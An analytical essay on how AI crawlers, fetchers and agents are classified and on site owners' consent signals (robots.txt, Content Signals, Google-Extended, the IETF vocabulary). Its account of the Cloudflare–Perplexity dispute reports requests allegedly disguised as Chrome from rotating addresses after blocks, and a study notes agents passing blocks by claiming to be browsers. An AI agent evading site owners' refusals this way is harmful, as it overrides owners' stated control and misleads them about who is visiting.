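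Cloudflare's directory of bots has eight more categories, including one for checkouts and another for data collection, and a bot can belong to several. A separate scale describes how an operator uses the content. "Immediate" means storing and reusing nothing, "reference" allows an index entry, an excerpt and a link back, and "full" allows summaries and reproduction. A chatbot that summarises a page for one person and stores nothing is hard to place on this scale, because the lack of storage points to "immediate" but the summary points to "full".

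Crawlers with more than one purpose are harder to handle. Lee and Becker list Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as combining Search with Training. Cloudflare counts such a crawler under every purpose it serves and applies the strictest rule. Under the policy it announced for 15 September 2026, a site owner who blocks Training also blocks Googlebot, which the site depends on for its place in Google's results. Cloudflare would prefer each company to run a separate crawler for each purpose, as Anthropic does. It has also taken the matter to the UK's competition authority, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*.

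Google offers site owners a different kind of control, called Google-Extended, which they can name in robots.txt even though no crawler visits under that name. Google's existing crawlers fetch the pages, and the rule affects only what the company does with them afterwards. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a site can use it to refuse Gemini training, and grounding in the Gemini apps and Google's developer platform Vertex AI, without leaving Google Search. It has no effect on AI Overviews or AI Mode, which put AI-written answers into Google Search, so an owner who wants ordinary search listings without appearing in those answers needs another method.

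If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for training and search to avoid fetching everything twice. This reduces traffic to the site, but the owner then can't tell from the crawler's name in the log all the ways the page will be used.

According to Nottingham and Krishnan, the underlying problem is that a site's preferences are visible when a crawler collects a page, but the operator may later put the copy to several uses. Google says robots.txt covers crawling and not the use of content, according to *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised at the end of October 2026 to support a shared signal against AI training. The signal applies to a use, so a site owner doesn't have to know which crawler collects pages for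 it. Anthropic began recognising the signal on 30 October, though a rule that names ClaudeBot still takes precedence.

### Hard cases

When a system fetches a page to answer a user's question and stores it in a shared cache, the request is a user-triggered fetch. If a later user's answer comes from the stored copy alone, there is no visit to classify. But some systems contact the site again, such as Google's crawlers and fetchers, which can check whether a page has changed and download it only if it has. That check would be a second user-triggered visit, though a very light one.

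What the operator keeps matters more here than what triggered the visit. Storing the page for other people goes beyond Cloudflare's "immediate" level of use. A cache of millions of pages would work much like a search index. But Cloudflare's definition of Search requires an operator to build its database proactively, and a cache grows only as people ask questions. None of the companies' definitions gives a size or an age at which a cache becomes an index.

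A research agent asked to compare the photography rules of forty museums might open each museum's front page, follow a link to "Visit" and then another to "House rules". These visits are user-triggered, because one person asked for the comparison and is waiting for the answer, but the software chooses every page by following links, as a crawler does.

Cloudflare would put the research agent in its Agent category. OpenAI says ChatGPT-User doesn't crawl the web automatically, but doesn't specify how many requests for one user would amount to crawling. Under the 2026 draft on crawler practice by Illyes and two colleagues, the agent would seem to be a crawler, because the person started only the task and not each request. Koster likewise treated Fish Search as a robot in 1995, although a user started every search. If a crawler must build an index or a dataset, the research agent isn't one, because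 it collects pages for a single answer. That seems the better test for naming the visit, but a small museum whose server receives sixty requests in a minute may care more that the agent follows links.

Suppose a user tells an agent to check the price of a camera at seven each morning and send a message if it falls. Notte (2026), for example, advertises browsers for Claude agents that can run on a schedule. On most mornings nobody has just asked for the check, and the user may have forgotten setting it up. But the user chose both the page and the time, so the program doesn't fit the definition of a crawler either.

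Google appears to count a visit as user-triggered even when the user gave the instruction in advance. On 23 November 2026, it listed Google-Apps-Script and Google-Cloud-Tasks as user-triggered fetchers. The first runs small programs that customers write and can start on a timer, and the second works through queues of jobs that customers set up. Cloudflare's Agent category fits scheduled visits less well, because it describes getting something done "right now", and price scraping fits under data collection. The most useful question is whose schedule the program follows. If ten thousand people wanted the price of the same camera, a sensible operator would fetch the page once each morning and share the result. The program would then be following the operator's schedule, and the price checks would have become a small crawl.

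A company that runs a page-to-text service can call the developer whose script uses it a user, and every fetch user-triggered, even if the script is collecting ten thousand pages for a dataset. Cloudflare's Browser Run, which renders pages for customers, is one such service. Cloudflare labels the service's access "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does, and gives the crawling function a separate identity. The category therefore depends on which function the developer calls, but a script can still crawl a site by calling the single-page function repeatedly.

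Google's lists aren't entirely consistent on such cases. GoogleDocs fetches addresses that people put into spreadsheet formulas, and ignores robots.txt as user-triggered fetchers generally do. Yet Google lists it among the special-case crawlers, which it describes elsewhere as working under an agreement between the site and a Google product, even though a person typing a formula has made no such agreement.

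The kind of visit depends on who gave the instruction and what the text is for, but an intermediary that fetches the text may not know its purpose. Lee and Becker propose that intermediaries add a line to each request stating which company is behind it and how that company will use the content. Site owners would still have to trust the intermediary to fill it in truthfully.

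## Acting on a user's behalf: the argument that an agent is only a browser

Google lets its user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt because a user requested the fetch. That reason depends on a longer argument, which people often shorten to the claim that an agent is only a browser. In full, it goes like this:

1. A person may read a public page.
2. A person may choose the software to read it with.
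3. An agent that fetches a page at a person's request is such software.
4. Rules written for crawlers do not bind such software.
5. So the agent may go where the person may.

"May" refers here to custom and fairness. The law is a separate question, and Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over part of it in a US court. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a test of how well online shops handle agents, cites network data showing that the kind of traffic this argument covers, crawling triggered by users' actions, grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

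Some defenders of the argument also set limits on the agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) holds that people entitled to read something should be free to delegate the reading to an authenticated agent, just as they should be free to use any browser. The entitlement still belongs to the user, so the agent must act only for the user's purposes and within any limits that would bind the user. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that an agent inherit its user's presumption of access, "no more, no less". A subscriber's agent could read subscribers' pages, but it couldn't copy a million pages for resale, because the subscriber can't legally do that either. *Delegation Rights* (2026) considers whether people may have a machine perform actions in their private accounts that they could perform by hand.

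### Cloudflare's accusation and Perplexity's reply

Perplexity, whose main product answers questions from web pages, was already using the argument in 2024. After Wired reported that Perplexity's chatbot ignored robots.txt in certain cases, a spokesperson replied that a user who enters a specific address "doesn't trigger crawling behavior", and compared the fetch to a user pasting an article into the chatbot. Alex Kozak, a technology policy consultant who used to work at Google, discussed the reply in Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* and thought the real disagreement was over what counts as a crawler.

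The larger dispute came on 4 August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its visits. Some of Cloudflare's customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and had also set up firewall rules to refuse requests from both of its named clients. They complained that Perplexity could still read their pages. To test this, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and that nobody could have found by following links. It disallowed all robots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's named clients at the firewall. Its staff then asked Perplexity about the domains, and the answers described their contents in detail.

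Cloudflare says that once it had blocked the named client, requests arrived with the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from internet addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and the addresses kept changing. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity made 3 to 6 million such requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, on top of 20 to 25 million a day under the name Perplexity-User. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and drew on other sites. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped even when Cloudflare removed the robots.txt rule and showed it only a block page, and it made no further attempts under another name.

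CyberScoop reported that a Perplexity spokesperson first called the post a "sales pitch", said its screenshots showed that nobody had accessed any content, and said the bot it named "isn't even ours". In a longer reply, covered in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, the company said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only for specialised tasks and made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it. It also defended user-driven fetching in principle, warning that treating such assistants as malicious bots would "criminalize email clients and web browsers" (quoted in Harrison, 2025, *Debating The Open Internet*). Perplexity also objected to an infrastructure company deciding which tools people could use to reach the web.

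Cloudflare's test is good evidence that software working for Perplexity read pages that their owner had closed to it. Hardly anyone else could have known the domains existed, so a visit just after a question about one of them almost certainly came from that question. But the test doesn't show crawling, because that would require visits that no user had prompted. Cloudflare's staff named a site and Perplexity fetched it, which is the situation the browser argument fits best.

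Cloudflare's estimate of 3 to 6 million requests is harder to assess. Many real people send the same Chrome string, and Cloudflare says only that it uses machine learning and network signals to tell Perplexity's requests from theirs. The estimate is 67 to 133 times Perplexity's figure, so at least one of the companies was badly wrong about the volume. Both had a stake in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells bot blocking and Perplexity depends on reaching pages.

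Even if Perplexity was right about the volume, that wouldn't explain the answers about the test domains. A page request made through a browser rented from BrowserBase is still made for Perplexity's product. Harrison, a partner at the investment firm Contrary, concludes that Perplexity seems to have done what Cloudflare described. One reason is that Perplexity first said the bot wasn't its own, then admitted occasionally using the service behind it. Another is that a site owner had found the same behaviour in server logs in June 2024.

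Cloudflare's own data partly supports Perplexity's description of its traffic as user-driven. Over the first 28 days of July 2025, requests from ChatGPT-User rose and fell with the time of day, as one would expect if people were triggering them, and requests from Perplexity-User showed a similar pattern. But the data covers only requests that carried those names, so it can't show whether people triggered the disguised ones.

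Even if it is correct, the browser argument answers only part of the accusation. It addresses whether robots.txt applies to a user's fetch, but Cloudflare's customers had also blocked Perplexity at the firewall. Permission to request a page doesn't guarantee receiving it, and changing an agent's name after a refusal needs a separate defence.

### Premise 1: a person may read a public page

Neither company disputed this. However, one request from a user can lead to many fetches. A chatbot asked whether whales sleep may open half a dozen pages on sites the user has never heard of. Site owners left their pages open to everyone at a time when visitors read slowly and stopped when they got bored.

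People planning a holiday are free to open twenty tabs, as a defender can point out, but being free to open each page doesn't entitle them to open any number of pages at any speed. *Towards an Agent-First Web* accepts this point by applying the limit on bulk copying to agents. But most of the difficult cases fall between twenty tabs and its example of a million pages.

### Premise 2: a person may choose the software

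People have long read the web through text-only browsers, enlarged the type and removed the ads. A commenter on Slashdot's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare's Accusations of 'Stealth' AI Scraping Are Based On Embarrassing Errors* (2025) argued that if sites could turn away AI agents for changing how readers see a page, they would soon turn away browsers with ad blockers, or perhaps every browser except Chrome.

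Publishers object that when an agent visits a page, often no person sees it. Harrison quotes one who complains that agents "won't see nor click any ads" and won't sign up for a newsletter. The usual reply is that readers never promised to look at ads, and that someone does read the agent's answer and can follow its link. This seems right about what readers owe a site, but it doesn't solve the separate problem of giving the site's owner a reason to keep publishing.

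*What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* objects that a browser works for the sites it visits as well as for its user. Sites want pages to look as they designed them and want some information about how people use them, while users want accessibility and protection from tracking. Browser makers and others negotiate these interests openly in standards bodies, and every user gets the same terms. On this view, people could choose freely among browsers that all kept to the same bargain. An agent that reduces a page to plain text for a model preserves little of the design or usage information that sites want.

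But people have always used some programs that break that bargain. Download tools such as wget save a page without displaying its design, and ad blockers remove the ads that fund it. Sites have mostly tolerated these programs, but that may be because few visitors used them. If so, the precedent is weaker for agents that millions of people use.

### Premise 3: the agent is such software

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) offers some support for this premise. Its draft note *Web User Agents* (2026) defines a web user agent as software that interacts with outside websites on its user's behalf, including generative AI systems that summarise pages or perform actions. The later version, *User Agents*, keeps the principle that such software serves its user first when interests conflict, though the W3C publishes notes of this kind without endorsing them.

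However, the draft also lists search engines as user agents, and their crawlers follow robots.txt, so being a user agent can't be enough for an exemption. An AI agent is a user agent in this technical sense, but that doesn't show that it acts in a person's place. The argument for an exemption holds only if the agent works for a particular person in roughly the way a browser does.

Dhir's *HTTP Agent Profile*, a proposal for how agents should identify themselves, separates agents from people using browsers. It defines an agent as a client that sends requests "without a human directly driving each interaction", and groups assistants based on language models with crawlers and scripts. Many sites seem to make a similar distinction in practice. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refused a visitor that declared itself an AI agent, and that most of these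 refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be a browser. A few intermediaries set most of the blocks, so the site owners may not have considered the distinction.

The difference in Dhir's definition is real, because the operator's software chooses the steps. Defenders can answer that a browser also makes requests its user never chose, such as those for a page's pictures and scripts, but those requests follow from the user's choice of page. An agent's model chooses the next page, even when the agent runs in the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

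Operators may also keep copies of pages and reuse them. Perplexity's defence relied on its agents using a page immediately to answer the person who had asked. A browser also keeps copies, but for its own user. If an operator stores a page and gives the text to a thousand strangers, the first user's request can't justify all of that, because that user had no authority to collect pages for other people. The operator can fairly reply that a shared copy spares the site a thousand visits. That is a good argument for caching, but it rests on the site's convenience rather than the user's freedom to read.

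Another possible test comes from the W3C draft, which requires a user agent to put its user's interests above those of the company that made it. An operator that saves pages to improve its next product is acting partly for itself. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents gain no private benefit from reading on a user's behalf. That may be true of the software, but the company behind it sells subscriptions and may learn from every visit.

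The argument is also weak for standing instructions, like the daily check on a camera's price. Nottingham (2011) pointed out on a W3C mailing list that a person may have been at the keyboard earlier, and that browsers also run updates and checks in the background. A Slashdot commenter described an agent told to watch eBay constantly for a good deal on a waffle iron. No person would see the pages it loaded, and eBay would pay to serve them. The person did ask for this, but the request justifies the visits less as time passes, especially if the person has since bought a waffle iron elsewhere.

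### Premise 4: crawler rules do not bind it

Kozak supports this premise by arguing that people have for decades understood crawlers as systems that request pages in bulk and follow a programmed method to choose the next address. The robots.txt standard by Koster and colleagues fits this understanding because it mentions the inconvenience to site owners if crawlers visit "the entirety of their URI space", meaning every address on the site. Fetching one address that a user has typed causes no such inconvenience.

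The robots.txt standard is worded loosely enough to cover automated clients other than crawlers, and many site owners now use the file for purposes other than limiting load. Kozak acknowledges that the file now mediates between large economic interests, and suggests either extending the standard to agents or writing separate rules for them. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, observes that such an agent fetches pages on demand for one user, as a browser does, but passes them to software, which arguably brings the agent under robots.txt. Because the agent only partly fits the role of browser or crawler, its developer can choose which role's rules to follow.

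A Slashdot commenter who generally sided with Perplexity proposed a compromise in which a program could fetch any address it was given without checking robots.txt, but would have to check before following any other link. A chatbot could open an address its user pasted in, but would have to check the file before opening a page it found through a search, as it does for most questions. The rule fits the old concern about programs that wander from link to link, and an operator could apply it without guessing anyone's intentions. It would apply robots.txt to far more page requests than OpenAI or Google now accept.

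### Comparison cases

A screen reader speaks the text of a page for a blind person. Apple's Safari team, quoted by Nielsen in *Can the Tide of AI Investment Life All Boats on the Web?*, thinks that an agent acting for a user is also "in effect, assistive technology" and that sites shouldn't single it out. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* reports that the team that develops WebKit, Safari's engine, wants improvements to a page's underlying structure to help users, assistive technology and agents alike. The comparison works well for an agent that clicks through a booking form for someone who finds the form difficult. But the Safari team also expects an agent to operate a site as its user would, and no user opens two hundred pages in a minute. A screen reader normally makes no extra requests to the site, and it lets its user hear the whole page.

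Google Read Aloud falls between the two. When a user asks, it fetches a page and reads it out, much as a screen reader does, but the site receives a separate visit from Google.

For anyone who accepts ad blockers, lost advertising alone isn't a reason to treat an agent differently from a browser. But someone using an ad blocker still chooses the page and reads the rest of it on the site, where the author's name and the subscription offer may be visible, while an agent's summary may leave out both.

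Nobody would object if a human assistant looked up the opening hours of forty museums for an employer. But the assistant reads at human speed and works for one person, whereas an agent's operator may serve millions of people at once. Similarly, a shop might welcome a customer's friend with a shopping list but turn away a delivery company that sends fifty pickers a day. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* adds that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, limits what a delegate may do. For example, an assistant sent to check opening hours has no authority to buy annual passes.

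**A browser that loads pages ahead** requests some linked pages before the user clicks, so that the next page appears immediately. The user may never open them, yet few people would call the browser a crawler. This counts against any rule that a person must have asked for every page. But it supports only a little extra fetching, because the links are on a page the user has open and the copies stay on the user's device.

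The argument that an agent is only a browser is strongest when the user names one address. The server delivers one page, much as it would to a browser, and the user knows where the text came from. Even then, the agent's operator also receives the page, so the argument also depends on what the operator does with its copy.

**A research run over hundreds of pages** is like the comparison of forty museums' photography rules, but on a larger scale. The user could in principle have read every page, perhaps in a month, but will probably see only a small fraction of the text. The agent can fairly claim to read on its user's behalf, but it has little basis for ignoring rules that protect a server from programs following links.

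**When an agent starts other agents**, the link to the user's request weakens further. If an agent divides a task among ten helpers and each of them starts ten more, one sentence from the user has set 111 agents to work, and a model wrote the instructions for 110 of them. A helper can't have more authority than the user gave the first agent. *Towards an Agent-First Web* treats the person and the agent together as the unit of access. Extending that idea to this case would make all 111 agents one visitor, subject to one person's limits, so that nobody could escape a limit by starting more agents.

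### Features that strengthen or weaken the claim

These cases differ in several ways at once, and most of the differences are matters of degree.

| | Stronger claim | In between | Weaker claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of page | The user gives the address | The model picks from search results | A helper agent follows links |
| Requests per instruction | One | A few dozen | Thousands |
| Time since the user asked | Seconds | A day, on a schedule the user remembers | A year, on a schedule the user has forgotten |
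| What the user receives | The whole page | A summary with a link | Usually nothing |
| The operator's copy | Deleted after the answer | Cached briefly for other users | Kept for an index or for training |

An agent's claim to be only a browser can be strong in one row of the table and weak in another. The waffle-iron buyer is waiting and chose the site, but sees almost none of the pages. A user who pastes in one address may have an excellent claim to that fetch, but that claim doesn't entitle the operator to keep the page for training. It therefore makes more sense to judge the operator's fetching, storing and reuse separately than to decide once whether its program is a browser. The number of requests probably matters most when a server is struggling, and the operator's copy probably matters most when the site owner is worried about reuse.

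A site owner can see few of these features in a server log. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes that agents declare whom they represent, at what scale and for what purpose. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes a system of anonymous tokens, announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a person can issue a token for that person's agent to show to other sites. A museum that received one would have some reason to think a person had sent the agent, but it would still have to trust the operator about how many pages the agent would read and who would keep them.

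## Consent: what a website owner can say, and to whom

A user's request explains why an agent visits a page, but the site's owner may not want the visit. Agent operators often argue that the owner consented by putting the page on the open web, while many owners say nobody asked them. Both can be right, because people use "consent" to mean at least four things: publishing without a barrier, staying silent, stating a preference and agreeing to terms.

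### Four meanings of consent

When a museum puts its opening hours on a page anyone can open, an operator can infer that the museum expects strangers to read them, and probably that it would be glad for a chatbot to pass them on. The museum may feel differently about the essays from its exhibition catalogue, which it also put online but sells as a book in its shop. An open page shows that its owner accepts readers, but it shows little about what they may do with the text or how many pages one reader may copy.

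By custom, a crawler may visit a site whose owner has left no instructions for robots, but this silence is so common that it is little evidence of what any owner wants. Cloudflare found in 2025 that only 37% of the top 10,000 domains on its network had a robots.txt file, and that 7.8% of those files disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. That is about 290 domains, and the owners of the other 9,700 or so can't all have considered the question and decided to allow it. An early draft of the Internet Architecture Board's *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025) notes that most publishers hadn't foreseen this use of their pages. Fewer than 5% of the files disallowed ClaudeBot or PerplexityBot, and Cloudflare took the gap between these figures and GPTBot's as a sign that some owners wanted to refuse training but hadn't listed every crawler they needed to.

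A rule against training shows what somebody with access to the museum's server wanted on the day they wrote it, and that person may have had no authority to decide. A contributor to the IETF's mailing list on AI preferences complained, in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, that technicians often add rules to fix a temporary problem and never remove them. The contributor had talked repeatedly with a deputy librarian of Congress about a rule that kept robots away from public-domain material on the Library of Congress website. The rule wasn't the Library's policy, yet the deputy librarian couldn't get anyone to remove it.

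A stated preference is much better evidence of what a website owner wants than silence is, and an operator that has read it can't claim ignorance. But the owner can't infer from this that the operator agreed to it. An owner may also be unable to give permission for everything on the site. If a museum invites everyone to train AI models on its site, it gives permission for its own text, but perhaps not for a photograph it borrowed from somebody else.

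Agreeing to terms requires two parties. When a person joins a museum's online forum and ticks a box, the museum can infer that they accepted its conditions, which may forbid automated copying. It can infer much less about a company whose fetcher opened a page with a link to the terms at the bottom, since perhaps nobody at the company saw them. Whether such terms are legally binding is a separate question.

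Terms can also favour the crawler's operator. Meta drew up commercial terms that would let it crawl websites linked to its business accounts, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. A bakery that advertises on Instagram could accept such terms without noticing that they covered its website. After a backlash, Meta removed training from the listed uses and postponed the terms to 20 November 2026. Sam Quigley of the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, objected that Meta hadn't expressly ruled training out, so it was "still potentially on the table."

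### When the owner, the author and the person described differ

Suppose a woman writes on a parenting forum that her brother, whom she names, lost his teaching job because of his drinking, and asks how to talk to him about it. The company that runs the forum allows all crawlers. A year later, a landlord considering the brother as a tenant asks a chatbot what it can find out about him, and the answer mentions the drinking.

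When a woman writes about her brother on a company's forum, the company can agree to serve the page, and she can agree to let other people copy the text she wrote. Neither can agree on behalf of her brother, who never visited the forum and may not know that the post exists. However, only the company controls the forum's robots.txt file.

In *The Great Scrape* (2025), American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog discuss the position of people like the brother. They argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly all the main principles of privacy law, including consent, transparency and limits on reusing data for a new purpose. In their view, scrapers have avoided facing this conflict mainly by acting as if anything public were free to take, although privacy law often protects publicly available information. They acknowledge that scraping also makes search engines, archives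 and valuable research possible.

In October 2024, data protection authorities including those of the UK, Canada and Australia took a similar position in a joint statement on scraping. They warned that a contract permitting someone to scrape personal data can't by itself make the scraping lawful. A site that allows it needs its own lawful basis, must be open about what it allows, and must obtain consent where the law requires it. So in the brother's case, the forum's permission wouldn't be enough to make scraping personal data lawful.

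Even without his consent, European data protection law lets a company process his personal data for a legitimate interest, provided that his own interests don't outweigh it. Nobody could run a search engine or a newspaper archive if every page that named someone needed that person's consent. But the operator still has to justify the use, and a landlord's curiosity about a private person's drinking is a poor justification. European law is also stricter about health information than about most other kinds.

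Retrieval is better for the brother than training in one respect, because his sister can keep the post out of later answers by deleting it. But retrieval also makes him easier to investigate. A search engine might have led the landlord to the thread, but an agent can read all of it, compare it with whatever else mentions the brother's name, and summarize what it finds in under a minute.

Authors and site owners can also disagree. Someone who writes bicycle repair instructions may want every chatbot to read them, while the platform that hosts them blocks all chatbots. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, points out that people who post on social media often don't control how others scrape their posts. The social network Bluesky proposed to let each user say whether others could use their posts for purposes such as generative AI, in effect giving each user a small robots.txt file. Some users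 thought Bluesky was changing its own position on AI training, and a backlash followed. The contributor to the IETF list had complained that robots.txt "gives inappropriate power for the platforms". Bluesky's plan would move some of that power to authors, but the people they write about would still have no say.

### Search yes, training no, answers no

Ordinary robots.txt rules name crawlers, whereas newer preference signals name uses. The museum could put two of these signals in one file:

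```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first group uses Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in September 2025. Cloudflare defines "search" as building an index and showing links with short excerpts, but not AI-written summaries. "ai-input" means giving a page to a model while it answers, as in retrieval-augmented generation, and "ai-train" means training or fine-tuning a model. In this line, the museum permits search but refuses use in AI answers and training. "Allow: /" still lets every crawler fetch every page, because the signals only concern how the text is used afterwards. If the museum had left out "ai-input", it would have neither granted nor refused permission for answers.

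The second group uses the shared signal for opting out of AI training, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised in October 2026 to support. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, wrote its specification, which puts a "policy token" where robots.txt normally has a crawler's name. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that the design leaves the grammar of robots.txt unchanged, so an owner can still exempt a folder with an ordinary "Allow" line. The token covers only training, and Kelley's draft states that it "is not a directive for crawling behavior", though a crawler that collects pages only for training may skip those it can't use. Training remains allowed if an owner doesn't write the token, and writing it doesn't affect copies that companies already hold.

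According to TechRadar, the companies plan to interpret the token differently. The IETF's working definition of training covers any process that changes a generative model's learned parameters, but OpenAI promises to respect refusals of "foundational generative AI training", which sounds narrower. If the owner has no separate rule for Google-Extended, Google will treat the token as a refusal of that too. The museum would then lose its citations in the Gemini apps, even if it objected only to training. Microsoft offers a separate setting for grounding. One option lets its own products, such as Copilot, use a page but excludes the grounding services it sells to other businesses.

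| Signal | Can it refuse training? | Can it refuse answers? | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Signals | Yes | Yes | Any operator that chooses to read it |
| Shared training token | Yes | No, except in the Gemini apps and some other Google products | Any operator that supports it |
| Google-Extended | Yes, for Gemini | In the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, but not in Google Search | Google |
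| EU reservation of rights | Yes | Unsettled | Anyone who copies work for text and data mining under EU law |

An owner can state the full preference, but no single signal yet carries it to every company that matters. Microsoft will begin to follow the token on 1 February 2027, and Google expects to do so early that year. Old refusals can also lapse. Rijo reports that Microsoft has treated two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as opt-outs from AI uses, but will stop on 1 March 2027. Microsoft will then treat an owner who refused in that form and misses the announcement as having stated no preference, which leaves training allowed.

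In the European Union, a machine-readable refusal can change what the law permits. The Copyright Directive of 2019 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, a broad term for automated analysis, unless the right holder has expressly reserved that use. For work on the open web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to reserve it. If the right holder says nothing, the law permits the copying without their consent. Nottingham and Krishnan cite the EU's AI Act as an example of a law that backs owners' preferences. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

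One common form of reservation is a line of code in the page. *Cloudflare Arms Website Owners in Fight Against AI Crawlers* (2026), a PYMNTS news report, has the line "tdm-reservation: 1" in its own header. The 1 means that the right holder reserves the use, and a 0 would mean that they don't. The line doesn't distinguish between search, training and answers, though an owner can add a link to a policy that does. Cloudflare tried to give Content Signals the same legal effect by including a notice that any refusal in them is a reservation under the directive.

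The directive lets the copyright holder, who may not be the site owner, reserve rights. On the parenting forum, the sister probably still owns the copyright in her post, and the company has only a licence to publish it. It's unclear whether the company can reserve her rights without asking her. The brother has no copyright in the post, so he can't use this mechanism.

### The dispute at the IETF

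The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in 2025 to agree on a common set of signals. The group's main document, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), defines the uses an owner can allow or refuse. A companion draft sets out how to attach those choices to web content. In July 2026, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August as the target for putting both forward as proposed standards, but listed the companion as expired. Keller and Thomson were still revising the vocabulary in September. Kelley's token has even less official status, because it is an individual's draft that the IETF hasn't endorsed. That draft expires in May 2027 unless renewed.

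In 2025, much of the group's argument was over a proposed category called "ai-use", for uses beyond training. Open Future (2026), a European think tank, reports that some participants thought the category too broad and wanted to limit the first version to training. The chairs replied that the group's charter covered more than training. The outcome matters for retrieval because a chatbot may read a page to answer a question without any training taking place. The token that the four companies promised to support covers only training, which is roughly what the critics of "ai-use" had wanted. Publishers who object to chatbots using their pages in answers have to rely on each company's own controls, or on signals that the company may not read.

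Publishers want that control because they value some uses of their pages and fear others. Lee's *Say it once*, a Cloudflare announcement from August 2026, describes a publisher that earns money from ads and wants to stay in the search index that sends it readers. It also wants to keep its articles out of training, and to be able to check that they stay out. A furniture shop may want every page open to training so that chatbots recommend its sofas. If signals can't separate these uses, both owners have to accept or refuse them all.

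The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks the IETF's work could do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. In June 2026, EFF lawyer Tori Noble warned in an article republished by Techdirt that this work could give website operators "veto power" over many valuable uses of public pages. For example, journalists scrape sites to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive keeps copies of pages that later disappear, and shoppers use automated tools to compare prices. Noble accepts that AI crawlers can overload sites and that publishers have reason to worry about their income, but objects to building publishers' business models into technical standards. Noble also points out that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries.

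Noble also criticizes a separate IETF project, Web Bot Auth, under which robots would prove their identity cryptographically. Noble fears that sites will admit only approved robots and charge them, which would shut out researchers and small companies. That danger is more direct than the danger from preference signals, because a site can use a verified identity to decide whom to block. A preference signal can keep robots out only if a law, or a company with the power to block, enforces it. Cloudflare already does this, as do the EU's rules on reservations to some extent. *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (2026), a draft about exceptions to the vocabulary, notes that the consequences of ignoring a preference could depend on how each jurisdiction treats it.

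Exceptions could meet part of the EFF's concern. An owner who refuses "AI" is probably thinking of chatbots, and may not mean to block an archive that uses a model to sort its collection or a tool that describes pictures to blind readers. Narrower categories would also help, because a publisher that can refuse training alone has less reason to refuse everything. On this point, the EFF and the publishers have more in common than their language suggests. But exceptions depend on operators describing themselves honestly, and a company collecting a training set could call it an archive.

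### Cloudflare's defaults

Most owners will never write any of these lines, so the default settings matter, and Cloudflare can set those for many of them. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced that for new domains from 15 September, Cloudflare would by default block Training and Agent visitors on pages with ads and allow Search everywhere. They reasoned that when an owner puts an ad on a page, the owner "meant for a person to land there and see it". Agents and training crawlers might take that person's place, whereas search usually sends people to the site. Search Engine Journal reported that existing customers on the free plan would also move to the new settings if they changed nothing.

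The reasoning is plausible, since a page with ads may earn nothing when only an agent reads it. But ads are only a rough guide to what an owner wants. The furniture shop might show a banner on its product pages and still want chatbots to read them, and a charity with no ads might object to training as strongly as any newspaper. On a free blogging service, the company that hosts the blog may have placed the ad, in which case it isn't evidence of what the writer wants.

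Cloudflare changed the plan before it took effect. Under the version that Lee announced in August, a new customer can tick a statement that they earn money from pages with ads on the domain. This sets Training to "Disallow", and customers who don't tick it start with no blocks. The default no longer covers agents, although the argument about human attention fits them better than it fits training crawlers, which don't usually visit in place of a particular reader. The new default is an improvement because it rests on something the owner has said. But the owner has said only how the site makes money, and Cloudflare infers from this that they want to block training crawlers.

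New customers also get Bot Preference Sync, which is on by default and writes their choices into robots.txt. It adds its rules above any the owner has already written, and Cloudflare updates the list of crawlers from time to time. An owner who refused training in September could therefore be refusing, by March, a crawler that didn't exist when they made the choice. Most such owners would probably approve. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that three settings can't express a policy that differs from one crawler to another. Lee answers that a customer who has a special arrangement with one company can turn the feature off and write the file by hand.

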